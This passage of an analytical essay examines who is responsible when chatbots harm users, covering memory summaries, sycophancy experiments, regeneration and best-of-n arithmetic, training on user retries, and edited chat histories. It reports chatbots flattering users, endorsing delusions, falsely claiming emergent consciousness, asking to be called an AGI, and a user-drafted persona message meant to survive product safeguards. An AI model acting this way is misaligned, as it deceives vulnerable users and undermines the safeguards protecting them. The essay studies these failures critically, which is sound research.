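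Jo never wrote that. Each of her six messages may have been accurate, but the summary is misleading because of a selection effect, since the messages described only the bad days and the good weeks went unrecorded. When Jo next asks about an unanswered text, the summary is in the model's context and looks like an established fact, so "She does this to you a lot" becomes a natural reply. It may seem to someone who reads only that chat that the chatbot made up a history of neglect, and to the company, which can see the stored line, that Jo supplied it. Both would miss that the product turned six bad days into a general description of a person.

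Memory can also contain things that a user never stated. Jain and colleagues cite work by Peters and Matz showing that language models can infer personality traits from conversations of just 15 turns. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI also allowed a user's history to override guideline-level defaults implicitly, without anyone giving an instruction.

Unlike with custom instructions, Jo supplied only the raw material for the memory. The product chose what to keep, how to word it and when to bring it back, and she may never have read the result. If the stored line caused the harm, "the user told it so" is a weak defence, and it gets weaker the more the summary differs from what she typed. The defence would be stronger if the product had shown her the line and she had left it there. Jain and colleagues suggest that chatbots pin the user's memory profile to the top of the screen and mark which details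 they used in each reply. Their concern is sycophancy, but the same display would help anyone trying to work out afterwards where a reply came from.

### Does personal context make chatbots agree more?

The best evidence here is an experiment that Jain and colleagues ran with 38 students at American colleges. For two weeks, the students asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a language model. They averaged 90 queries each, and a typical history was about 34,000 tokens long.

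The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that they had. The dilemmas were about everyday subjects such as eating habits, exercise and travel, and each ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" The models answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. Each model gave 1,140 replies for each kind of personal context (38 students, ten dilemmas, three replies each). GPT-4o judged the replies and counted one as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

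| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with memory profile | Change with full chat history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

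The increase for GPT 4.1 Mini was smaller than for the other models, but only 27 per cent of its replies had been critical without the memory profile, so it had less room to get worse. The profile removed well over half of those critical replies, and between half and two-thirds of the critical replies from Gemini and Claude.

Oddly, a short profile increased sycophancy much more than the complete history it came from. The most likely reason is that the researchers supplied the profile along with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than what the context contains. Their experiment can't separate the two. A further test could give the models the same instruction with somebody else's profile, or an empty one. If sycophancy rose just as much, the cause would be the instruction, which in a commercial product comes from the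 company.

The researchers also filled the context with conversations from a public dataset that were unrelated to the students. Sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, this was close to the effect of the students' own histories. Some of the extra agreement therefore seems to come from the amount of text in the context, regardless of its content. A chatbot may become more agreeable over a long conversation without the user having said anything to cause it.

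What users had revealed did matter for political explanations. Students rated how closely explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini matched their own views, on a four-point scale. Including the chat history in the context made no significant difference on average. Ratings improved only when the model had inferred the student's politics, and were a quarter to half a point higher when its understanding was very accurate than when it had none.

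I don't think these figures apply to suicidal or delusional users. A model that judges someone's table manners too leniently may still dispute a delusion. The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on about four replies in five. Llama's results are less reliable than the rest because the researchers had to discard 38 per cent of the student histories after it produced gibberish. The researchers built the memory profiles themselves because the companies don't give outside programs access to their memory features, so the table doesn't measure ChatGPT's memory.

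The models are also old by now. GPT 5.1, the only one on which neither kind of personal context had a significant effect, left ChatGPT in March 2026. Its result shows that the problem isn't inevitable, although a study of 38 people could miss a small effect. Flattery hadn't disappeared by the autumn. According to Releasebot, OpenAI released an update on 29 October 2026 that reduced "overly flattering language" in GPT-6 for Free, Go and signed-out users but left the main model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged.

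### A personality in a pasted message

Authorship is hardest to assign for one participant in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, who had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality. The participant wanted that personality to survive despite the product's safeguards, and kept revising the message while pasting it into new conversations.

The way these products work helps explain why users would want such a message. A new chat starts without the old one in its context unless memory supplies part of it. A very long chat can also lose its own beginning, because ChatGPT drops some of the text when a conversation grows too long for the model to process, and the user may not notice. Someone attached to a personality would see it fade or vanish and look for a way to keep it. A pasted description works quite well, for the same reason that a character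 definition does.

| Step | The user's part | The chatbot's part |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Engaged in it repeatedly | Played along |
| Request | Asked for a message to keep the personality despite safeguards | None |
| First version | Set the purpose | Chose words such as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed" |
| New chats | Pasted the message in | Replied with the message in its context |
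| Revisions | Kept changing the message | Possibly suggested changes; the published summary doesn't say |
| Explanation | Not recorded in the summary | Claimed emergence and told the user "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding" |

The user clearly steered the conversations towards continuity by pasting the text into each new chat, which would otherwise have begun with an ordinary assistant. The chatbot had more influence over the personality itself, since the user asked for it to be preserved and the chatbot supplied the words "holy" and "untamed". If the first version had been plainer, the character in the later chats would have been too.

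Pasting also gave the chatbot's words a user's authority. Under the ranking in the 2025 Spec, a chatbot's own messages have no authority over its later behaviour. Once the user pastes the same sentences into a new chat without quotation marks, they count as the user's text, and the model should follow them unless a higher rule forbids it. Someone reading only the new chat would see that the user told the chatbot to be mythic and sensuous, but not that a chatbot had written the instruction.

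OpenAI partly anticipated this in its 2025 Spec, where it warns models about pasted text that a user may not have read carefully and tells them to ask before taking any action that could have serious consequences. That advice is aimed at hidden commands, such as instructions to forward emails, and would do little about a love letter that the user has read many times.

Responsibility for the revisions is harder to assign. Suppose the user kept the changes that brought the most striking replies and dropped the rest. After enough rounds, the message would be very good at producing striking replies, including claims of consciousness, even if neither the user nor the chatbot had intended that. It isn't clear from the published summary whether this happened, and outsiders can't check because the researchers aren't releasing the full logs, to protect participants' privacy.

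The model seems to me most clearly responsible for the last step. The chatbot could have honestly explained that the personality had returned because the user had pasted in a description of it. A description of a timid accountant would have brought back a timid accountant just as reliably. Instead, the chatbot presented the effect of the text as the emergence of something new and credited the user with having built it. The published request was for a lasting personality, which doesn't require a false account of why it lasted. But a context full of mythic language and role-play, which the user had helped to create, makes such a claim more likely.

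This participant wasn't a complete exception. The researchers found verbal or behavioural rituals in six of the nineteen logs, and describe users who invented coded messages to carry "their" chatbot into a new session and check that it was still the same one. One began with the greeting "the wave is fleeting", which was meant to confirm the chatbot's identity. A chatbot will almost always pass such a test. If the product has stored the phrase in memory, the model can produce the expected response without having a continuing identity. If it hasn't, a model that plays along will probably write something mystical that sounds like recognition.

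### Getting more than the prompt asked for

Another participant in the Stanford logs shows how an ordinary request can matter in a crisis. This user asked the chatbot for mind-blowing insights about philosophy, mind and reality. The replies became less and less grounded, until the chatbot created a new framework for physics called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user then helped develop.

The request was partly to blame, because it called for something astonishing and sober physics would have disappointed. But the user didn't ask for anything false, and many true things about mind and reality would amaze most people. The user also didn't ask the chatbot to present its inventions as discoveries. If the user had written "make up a theory of physics for my novel", the same theory would have been requested fiction. A different participant came closer to asking for the harm itself by telling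 the chatbot to disregard reality, after which the two conversed in obscure metaphors. Even then, a model could have treated the request as a game and stopped when the user began to take it seriously.

*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports similar stories from interviews with nine people who had been through such spirals. Many had started with practical tasks before shifting towards emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. In a recurring pattern, user and chatbot built a complex theory together while the chatbot strongly praised it. Several interviewees described romantic or other attachments they had not set out to form. These accounts add limited support because the Stanford team reports that many of the same people took part in both studies, and because people explaining a painful episode afterwards may understate what they had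 wanted from it.

A chatbot can also request a persona for itself. In one of the Stanford logs, a user became convinced that they had discovered a new branch of mathematics. The chatbot compared the user to geniuses and asked to be addressed as an artificial general intelligence. If the user had then saved that name in their custom instructions, every later chat would have started with an instruction that looked like the user's own idea.

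## Regenerating a reply until a preferred one appears

A user without a persona or custom instructions can still shape a conversation by regenerating replies until a preferred one appears. Each new reply is drawn from the same probabilities as the last, so the effect depends mainly on how likely the preferred reply was and how many times the user tries.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a certain kind of reply has probability p on each try. Each try fails to produce it with probability 1 − p, so n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the reply at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

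| Chance on one try | Within 5 tries | Within 10 tries | Within 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |

A reply that comes up once in twenty tries is more likely than not to have appeared by the fourteenth. Each try takes a tap and a few seconds of reading, so even thirty tries take little effort. Regenerating may also be free. On Caveduck, a companion app where users spend credits to chat, a new version of a reply counts as part of the same message.

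The effect compounds when a user selects at several turns in a row. Suppose a conversation turns dark only if the chatbot gives a particular kind of reply at each of five turns, with a 20 per cent chance each time. A user who always accepts the first reply will end up there with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about once in 3,100 conversations. A user who generates up to five replies per turn has a 67 per cent chance at each turn, and will end up there in about one conversation in seven. A user who keeps regenerating until that kind of reply appears is certain to get there, after an average of 25 replies in total.

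A user who never regenerated would get the same five-turn transcript just as often from a chatbot with a 67 per cent chance of giving the dark reply. A transcript is therefore much weaker evidence about the model when the number of tries is unknown.

Engineers who compare models have to guard against this effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In some of the tests, annotators chatted with a character and saw a reply from each of two models at every turn. The software then continued the conversation from one of the two replies at random, regardless of which one the annotator preferred, so that the history would not favour either model. When a user regenerates a reply until they get one they prefer, the conversation always continues from the preferred reply.

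### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that tries are independent, that p stays constant, and that the user always chooses the reply in question when it appears. Real conversations violate all three assumptions, in ways that can make the result too high or too low.

Treating replies as independent is a fair approximation when the button samples again from the same context. The bigger problem is that outsiders rarely know p for that context and use an average instead. Suppose testers find that a chatbot endorses a grandiose idea in 5 per cent of its replies. It might never do so in half of its conversations and do so 10 per cent of the time in the other half. The chance of an endorsement within 30 tries, averaged over all users, would then be 48 per cent, instead of the 79 per cent the formula gives for a uniform 5 per cent. Using a published average will therefore tend to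 overstate the chance that regenerating produces the preferred reply.

The probability can also change from turn to turn, because each kept reply becomes part of the context. The next table repeats the five-turn example, using invented figures, for a model whose replies follow the direction of the conversation and for one that becomes more cautious as the conversation gets darker.

| Chance of the dark reply at turns 1 to 5 | Whole path, one try a turn | Whole path, up to five tries a turn |
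|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.03% | 14% |
| 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.7% | 49% |
| 20%, 10%, 5%, 2%, 1% | 0.00002% | 0.03% |

With the drifting model, the user does most of the selecting in the early turns, and by the fifth turn the dark reply is the more likely one even without regenerating. With the cautious model, the same amount of regenerating rarely produces the dark conversation. The user behaves identically in both cases, but the outcome is more than a thousand times as likely with the drifting model, so it depends heavily on how the company has trained its model to respond when a conversation is going wrong. Jain and colleagues found that some models agree more when their context is full of unrelated chat, which suggests that upward drift is a real possibility, although they tested everyday dilemmas and older models.

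Users are also less single-minded than the formula implies. Suppose Jo half wants to hear that her sister is angry, but accepts any other reply half the time. If the accusing reply has a 20 per cent chance on each try, she ends up with it at a given turn 33 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a determined user. Her chance of ending up with it at all five of five turns is 0.4 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the determined user.

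A user may also regenerate to get rid of a reply. If they reject every reply that contains an accusation and give up after the fifth try, they are left with an accusation only if all five replies contain one. This happens to about one such user in 3,100 if each reply has a 20 per cent chance of containing an accusation, but to about a third of them if the chance is 80 per cent. A log in which a user kept trying to get rid of a harmful reply and kept receiving it would therefore be strong evidence against the model.

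### How far selection can move the replies

Researchers use the term best-of-n for drawing n replies and keeping the one that scores highest by some preference. Companies do this with automated scorers. A user who reads several versions and keeps a favourite does it by hand, and the mathematics is the same if the user compares all n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability of each reply under best-of-n, which means drawing n replies and keeping the most liked. All possible replies are ranked from least to most liked. If F(y) is the chance that a single draw ranks no higher than reply y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it ranks lower, then best-of-n yields y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

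Suppose Jo draws four replies from the original split of 70 per cent reassurance, 20 per cent questions and 10 per cent accusations against the sister, and keeps the one she likes best. She likes accusations most and reassurance least. She keeps a reassuring reply only if all four are reassuring, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. She keeps a question if there is at least one question and no accusation, which has a probability of 0.9⁴ − 0.7⁴, or 42 per cent. In the remaining 34 per cent of cases she keeps an accusation, which is more than three times the original rate.

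The standard measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each reply, take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, then average this over the replies that the user ends up keeping. The result is in units called nats, and zero means that selection changed nothing. For best-of-n, the divergence can't exceed

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With four tries, the limit is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats. Since e^0.64 is about 1.9, selection makes the kept replies at most about 1.9 times as likely as they would otherwise have been, on a geometric average. The shift in Jo's example is 0.47 nats, which is below the limit. The limit rises slowly with more tries, reaching 2.4 nats at 30.

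Several earlier papers, including one by Hilton and Gao (2022), treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound and showed that it can be far too high. For example, if a model has just two possible replies, each with a 50 per cent chance, selection can raise the preferred one to 100 per cent at most. The divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many times the user tries, while the formula's value grows without limit. The bound is nearly exact when each reply is rare, as with long replies whose precise wording almost never recurs. They also cite later theoretical work by Mroueh (2024), who extended the bound to a wider class of random processes, and by Gui and colleagues (2024), who found that best-of-n satisfies the selector nearly as well as any method could for a given shift.

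A cruder limit is more useful for arguments about a single reply. Trying n times can't make any kind of reply more than n times as likely. If a company says its chatbot would give a certain reply only once in 10,000 tries, five tries raise the chance to at most 1 in 2,000. Regeneration would be a poor explanation for that reply unless the user had regenerated hundreds or thousands of times. The number of replies the chatbot gives across all users might explain it better. Chai Research, the company behind the companion app Chai, has reported serving over 70 million responses a day. At that rate, a one-in-10,000 reply would appear about 7,000 times a day without anyone regenerating.

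Many users don't set a number of tries and continue until a reply is good enough. Beirami and colleagues also analyse this method, under the name "rewind-and-repeat". If a share w of the model's replies is good enough, the user needs 1/w tries on average, and the divergence is ln(1/w). For the accusation with a 10 per cent chance, that is an average of ten tries and a divergence of 2.3 nats. Jo's persistence ensures that the chatbot accuses her sister, but how it does so still depends on the model, because retrying doesn't change how likely each accusation is relative to the others. If the model's accusations usually come with advice to stop speaking to the person, she will probably get that advice too, without having looked for it.

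Regenerating can only produce replies that the chatbot already had some chance of giving. A language model assigns nearly any text at least a tiny probability, so when a reply is impossible, the cause is usually the surrounding software, which may discard the least likely tokens before each draw or block a finished reply. Nie and colleagues describe automatic checks that reject unsafe replies while people are chatting. So if a user obtained a harmful reply purely by regenerating, the whole product, including its filters, was capable of giving it in that context, though the user may have done a great deal to create the context.

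### How often people regenerate, and why

There is little public data on how often users regenerate replies. In an undated post accompanying a March 2023 paper, Chai Research reported that users retried around 20 per cent of responses, edited 3 per cent and rated 1 per cent. With about 11 responses per conversation, that makes roughly two retried replies in an average chat.

The figure is hard to apply to users of other chatbots. Chai was an app for role-play and entertainment, and the chatbot in the paper ran on GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, so users may have had more bad replies to reject. The average also does not show how retries are distributed among users. If users rejected every version with the same 20 per cent probability, they would reach a fifth version on only one message in 625. It seems more likely that some people hardly ever use the button and others use it constantly.

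Longer conversations give a user many more chances to choose among replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2 per cent had more than 500. At the average retry rate, a 500-message conversation in which the chatbot wrote half the messages would contain 50 retried replies.

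Irvine and colleagues also released a dataset of 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply with a yes-or-no mark for whether the user had asked for another. The mark doesn't give n, which the formulas above require, or the user's reason.

Research on chat logs has mostly examined what users type after a reply they dislike, rather than their use of regeneration. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracts over 170,000 pieces of such feedback from conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines feedback in two large public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. In its section on regenerating responses, the researchers, not the users, regenerate replies with stronger models to see whether the new ones are better. Neither study measures how often users regenerate replies.

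The reasons for regenerating are therefore mostly guesswork. Irvine and colleagues assume that a user who regenerates a reply found it unsatisfying. That is probably right but not very informative, because the reply could have been too long, factually wrong, out of character or too kind. People also regenerate out of curiosity about what else the chatbot might write.

Studies of companion apps show that users often object to the chatbot's excesses. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults who had dated a chatbot, reports that companions were quick to escalate the relationship, acted jealously and insisted on sexual intimacy that users did not always want. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had set up a character as a parent but found that the chatbot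 kept "turning the relationship sexual". In such cases the replies were apparently common enough to appear without users selecting for them, and a user with a regenerate button would be using it to avoid them. However, these are the users' own accounts, and participants in the diary study chose which parts of their chats to share.

Some users work hard to make a companion behave better. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) describes people who responded to a companion's discriminatory remarks by stepping out of the story in a bracketed note, or by writing the companion's change of heart themselves. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews and 43 survey responses, some participants described being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship. One participant welcomed the change to GPT-5 because the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".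 A user with those tastes would regenerate a flattering reply and keep one that disagreed with them.

Neither study can establish how common such tastes are, because both samples are small and consist of people willing to talk to researchers about their companions. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful Claude conversations received a higher than usual rate of thumbs-up, which is evidence of the opposite preference. The present evidence doesn't justify assuming either that a user who regenerated heavily was looking for the worst reply or that they weren't.

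### How choices become training data

A company can use its users' choices to change what its chatbot says to everyone. Chai's 2023 system is an early and unusually well-documented example. Irvine and colleagues labelled a reply 0 if the user regenerated it and 1 if not. They trained a small language model to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. When a user sent a message, the chatbot generated four replies, and the app displayed the one that the small model predicted the user was least likely to regenerate.

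Suppose Jo had been a Chai user who discarded the reassuring reply and the question but kept the accusation. Under Chai's rule, the first two would count as failures and the accusation as a success. If another user discarded an accusation because it was upsetting, it would count as a failure. The scores the model learns to give therefore depend on how many users of each kind there are and how often they regenerate replies. Someone who tries fifteen times to get an accusation contributes many more labels than someone who reads a reassuring reply and stops there.

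Irvine and colleagues tested three versions of the scoring model for thirty days, each on a separate group of new users. The table shows the changes relative to having no scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
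| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Training on retries hardly lengthened conversations, but it improved retention twice as much as training on whether the chat continued. That suggests regenerations help predict whether people will come back. The results don't measure whether coming back was good for them. The paper is also rough, with an "X" in places where a number should be, and it is a company's evaluation of its own product. But Chai evidently believed the result. In a timeline on its website, Chai Research says that in June 2023 it deployed a larger scoring model, trained on 100 million signals, to reduce retries and lengthen chats.

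This kind of system selects among replies before the user does. If the scoring model gave the highest scores to accusations, which Jo prefers, the first reply she saw would be the best of four, and her chance of an accusation would be 34 per cent instead of 10. Over five tries, the system would draw twenty replies, and her chance of seeing at least one accusation would be 88 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if the app generated and showed only one reply per try.

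Companies can also train a model to give the selected kind of reply on the first attempt, so they don't have to generate extra ones. Beirami and colleagues mention that the makers of Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, used best-of-n replies as training examples, and they list several later methods that do the same. Nie and colleagues did something similar with real conversations from Meta's apps. They generated several replies to a user's message, scored them, and added the best one to the training data if its score was high enough.

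The scores at Meta came mainly from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Nie and colleagues mention regeneration among user behaviours, but found such signals noisy. They used only two signals to select training data, namely whether the user was likely to continue within ten minutes and whether the user was likely to give a thumbs-up. This is a reason for caution in telling Meta's users that their regenerations trained the model.

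They also found that a company can rely too heavily on a scorer when selecting replies. For one version of the model, the scorer rated the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7 per cent of the time on user traffic, well above the usual range. When the company released that version, its measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9 per cent. The model had become better at getting high scores than at satisfying people, so Nie and colleagues afterwards tried to keep the share of comparisons won by new replies below 65 per cent.

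The best-known case of user feedback going wrong involved ratings instead of regenerations. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

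Regenerations could plausibly mislead a company in the same way, since a user who enjoys flattery has no reason to regenerate a flattering reply. This is an inference, though, and OpenAI's account is not evidence that the company trained on regenerations or that they contributed to the problem.

### User preference and model disposition

Training on user choices makes it harder to attribute the model's probabilities to the company and the selection to the user. Suppose a company trained a model on best-of-four replies chosen by people who liked accusations, and the training copied their selection perfectly. Jo's chances of getting an accusation would then be as follows.

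| | Jo accepts the first reply | Jo tries up to five times for an accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 10% | 41% |
| After the training | 34% | 88% |

An outsider who tested the new model on Jo's question would find accusations in about a third of its replies and would correctly call that a disposition of the model. But that disposition came from other users' preferences. Even if Jo never regenerates a reply, she now gets an accusation more than three times as often as before.

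If she regenerates and ends up with the accusation, her extra tries and the training both help explain it. The chance would have been 34 per cent without her extra tries, which added 54 points, and 41 per cent without the training, which added 47. The two contributions overlap, as they did for the suspicious user and the chatbot that played along.

Jo chose among a few replies on one evening, perhaps in distress, and had no way of knowing that other people's choices had already influenced them. The company, by contrast, decided to treat a retry or a thumbs-up as a judgment of quality. It also decided how much weight to give that judgment and what to check before release. Writing about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI accepted that interpreting user feedback correctly was ultimately its own responsibility.

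## Editing messages and rewriting the chatbot's replies

Users who regenerate a reply can keep only what the chatbot produced. When users edit their own earlier messages, every line in the transcript is still correctly attributed, but if they rewrite the chatbot's reply, a line attributed to the chatbot may be their own. That possibility became a public dispute in the case of Sewell Setzer III, the Florida teenager whose mother sued Character.AI.

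### Two kinds of edit

Suppose Jo asks a chatbot whether her sister is angry with her, and it replies that people go quiet for many reasons. Jo wants a different answer and has several ways to try to get one.

| What Jo does | What the model then reads | Who wrote the chatbot's earlier line |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "No, she's angry" | Her question, the reassurance and her objection | The model |
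| Edits her question to "Why is she angry with me?" | The new question | No earlier line remains |
| Rewrites the reassurance as "She's punishing you" and asks what to do | Her question, the accusation marked as the chatbot's reply, and her new message | Jo |

If Jo objects to the chatbot's reassurance, it stays in the context and may restrain later replies. If she edits her question instead, she starts a new branch in which the chatbot never reassured her. A transcript of that branch correctly shows who wrote each message but omits her milder original question and the calm reply. If she rewrites the reply to accuse her sister, the transcript presents her words as the chatbot's.

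Users may rewrite a reply for ordinary reasons, such as correcting a name or cutting an unwanted sexual remark. On its help page, the companion app Caveduck invites users to edit anything that looks wrong in their own messages or the character's, and says the AI will learn from the edits. This could mean that the company trains on the edited text, or only that the model reads it in the same chat.

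Even rare edits add up over a long relationship with a chatbot. At the 3 per cent editing rate that Chai Research reported, a user would rewrite 150 of 5,000 replies.

### Why a rewritten reply carries forward

The software marks each turn in the context as the user's or the chatbot's, and the model usually has no other record of who wrote it. If a sentence the user wrote has the chatbot's marker, the model processes it as the chatbot's. An app may show an "edited" label on the screen, but the label doesn't affect the model unless the app also puts it into the context.

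The model then tends to continue in the same way. Language models pick up patterns from the text they are given, which researchers call in-context learning. In most of the writing they learned from, a speaker who has just accused someone doesn't immediately defend that person. After "She's punishing you", a likely next reply offers a reason for the punishment. OpenAI's 2025 ranking gives the chatbot's earlier messages no authority as instructions, but those messages can still influence a reply.

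Suppose, with invented figures, that each later reply has a 5 per cent chance of blaming Jo's sister if the reassurance stays, and a 50 per cent chance if Jo rewrites it. Over the next ten replies, the expected number of accusations is five with the rewrite and 0.5 without it. The model would generate all five, and no app would label them as edited. Counting edits would attribute only one of the six accusations to Jo, the reply she rewrote, although nine-tenths of the later ones would not have appeared without her edit.

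Another model might go straight back to 5 per cent, and Jo's edit would then be a single odd line in an otherwise calm conversation. How much a rewritten reply affects later replies depends on the model as well as on the user who rewrote it.

### Models given a history they did not write

In the closest experiment, reported in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models a conversation that another chatbot had written, marked so that each model would process the chatbot's side as its own. They explain that a model has no formal basis for telling inserted history from history it generated, because the two look identical.

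A researcher created the conversation in the ordinary ChatGPT interface in September 2025, playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-5.0 Instant wrote the replies. The conversation ran to 116 turns, or about 30,000 tokens. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name "Anima", claimed to be developing consciousness and started keeping a log of evidence with Lee.

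Each model then answered test messages with none of this history, with the first 50 turns, or with all 116. Twelve messages, on subjects such as stopping medication or hiding beliefs from a psychiatrist, appeared at all three lengths. Four more made sense only after the full history. This produced 200 replies. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true or adding to it, and on four protective ones, such as questioning the belief or referring the user to other people. The raters didn't know which model had written each reply.

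| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 1.50 and then 2.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 with the full history |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change from a high starting risk of 1.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
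| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns |

GPT-4o shows the carry-forward effect most clearly. When asked about consciousness with no history, it denied having any. With the full history, in which earlier turns attributed to it had claimed consciousness, it described itself as "an emergent mind". The full history had the opposite effect on the two safest models, which treated it as a sign that Lee was unwell. Even so, a few of Claude's replies to the full history accepted parts of the delusion, and one continued in the role of Anima while directing Lee to outside help.

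A chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier lines is therefore strong in some models and weak in others. A company can't argue that a user's rewriting made the later replies inevitable if a different model would have broken off. However, the comparison has to be with models from the same period. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out in late 2025, so they provide little evidence of what a company could have built two years earlier.

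The experiment also shows that when a chatbot apologises for earlier replies in a transcript, or defends them, this is no evidence that it wrote them. GPT-5.2 apologised to Lee for having continued metaphors that now felt real to him, and Claude wrote "I failed you". When the researchers revealed that this was a test and asked for an assessment of the conversation, GPT-4o defended the replies as having promoted mental well-being, and Gemini said it had reinforced the delusions. In all four cases, another model had written the replies.

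Users who edit alarming statements out of their own messages, perhaps from embarrassment, may give a safer model less reason to intervene. In one reply, GPT-5.2 quoted Lee's earlier statement that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was still certain of, and called it a red flag. It could not have quoted the statement if Lee had removed it.

The researchers used only sixteen test messages and generated a single reply to each at each history length. They generated five more replies in each of two cases, which gave some reassurance that the single replies were typical. All five of Claude's kept the same stance, while four of Grok's encouraged a veiled suicidal statement and one hedged.

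*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for using an adaptive script, testing only five models, and leaving out delusions about AI itself. The adaptive script matters less here, because Nicholls and colleagues froze the conversation before giving it to the models. The criticism about AI delusions is only partly fair. The central belief was about a simulation, but the chatbot in the history claimed to be conscious, and several test messages asked about that or about love.

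### How far other kinds of text shift a model

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied less extreme conversations. They asked a model for its position, gave it a task that added text to the context, and asked again. In some tasks, another model debated it or tried to persuade it for up to ten rounds. The questions for these tasks were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In other tasks, the model read long political texts or did research online, and the questions came from political surveys. The table shows how often the stated position changed.

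| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

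Authorship could explain the gap between debate and reading, since a debating model has its own earlier turns in the context, while a reading model has only other people's words. The gap could also have other causes, because the two halves of the study used different questions and a debate includes an opponent who argues back.

Geng and colleagues also tested the models' actions, for instance by offering tools that matched opposite positions. After debate, GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6 per cent of cases, less often than its stated views. With persuasion, stated views changed in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. If chatbots behave similarly with distressed users, a rewritten line could immediately change what the chatbot asserts but affect what it recommends only later.

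The researchers also tested whether particular sentences caused the shift. In three conservative texts, they blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each of ten survey topics. Grok 4 changed its position in 90 per cent of cases with the complete texts, 83 per cent with the 50 most relevant sentences missing, and 90 per cent with 200 missing. The shift seems to have come from the overall tenor of the texts. These were books and policy documents, so the result may not carry over to a chat. If it does, restoring one rewritten reply to its original wording would have little effect once twenty later replies had adopted its tone.

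### What would test rewriting directly

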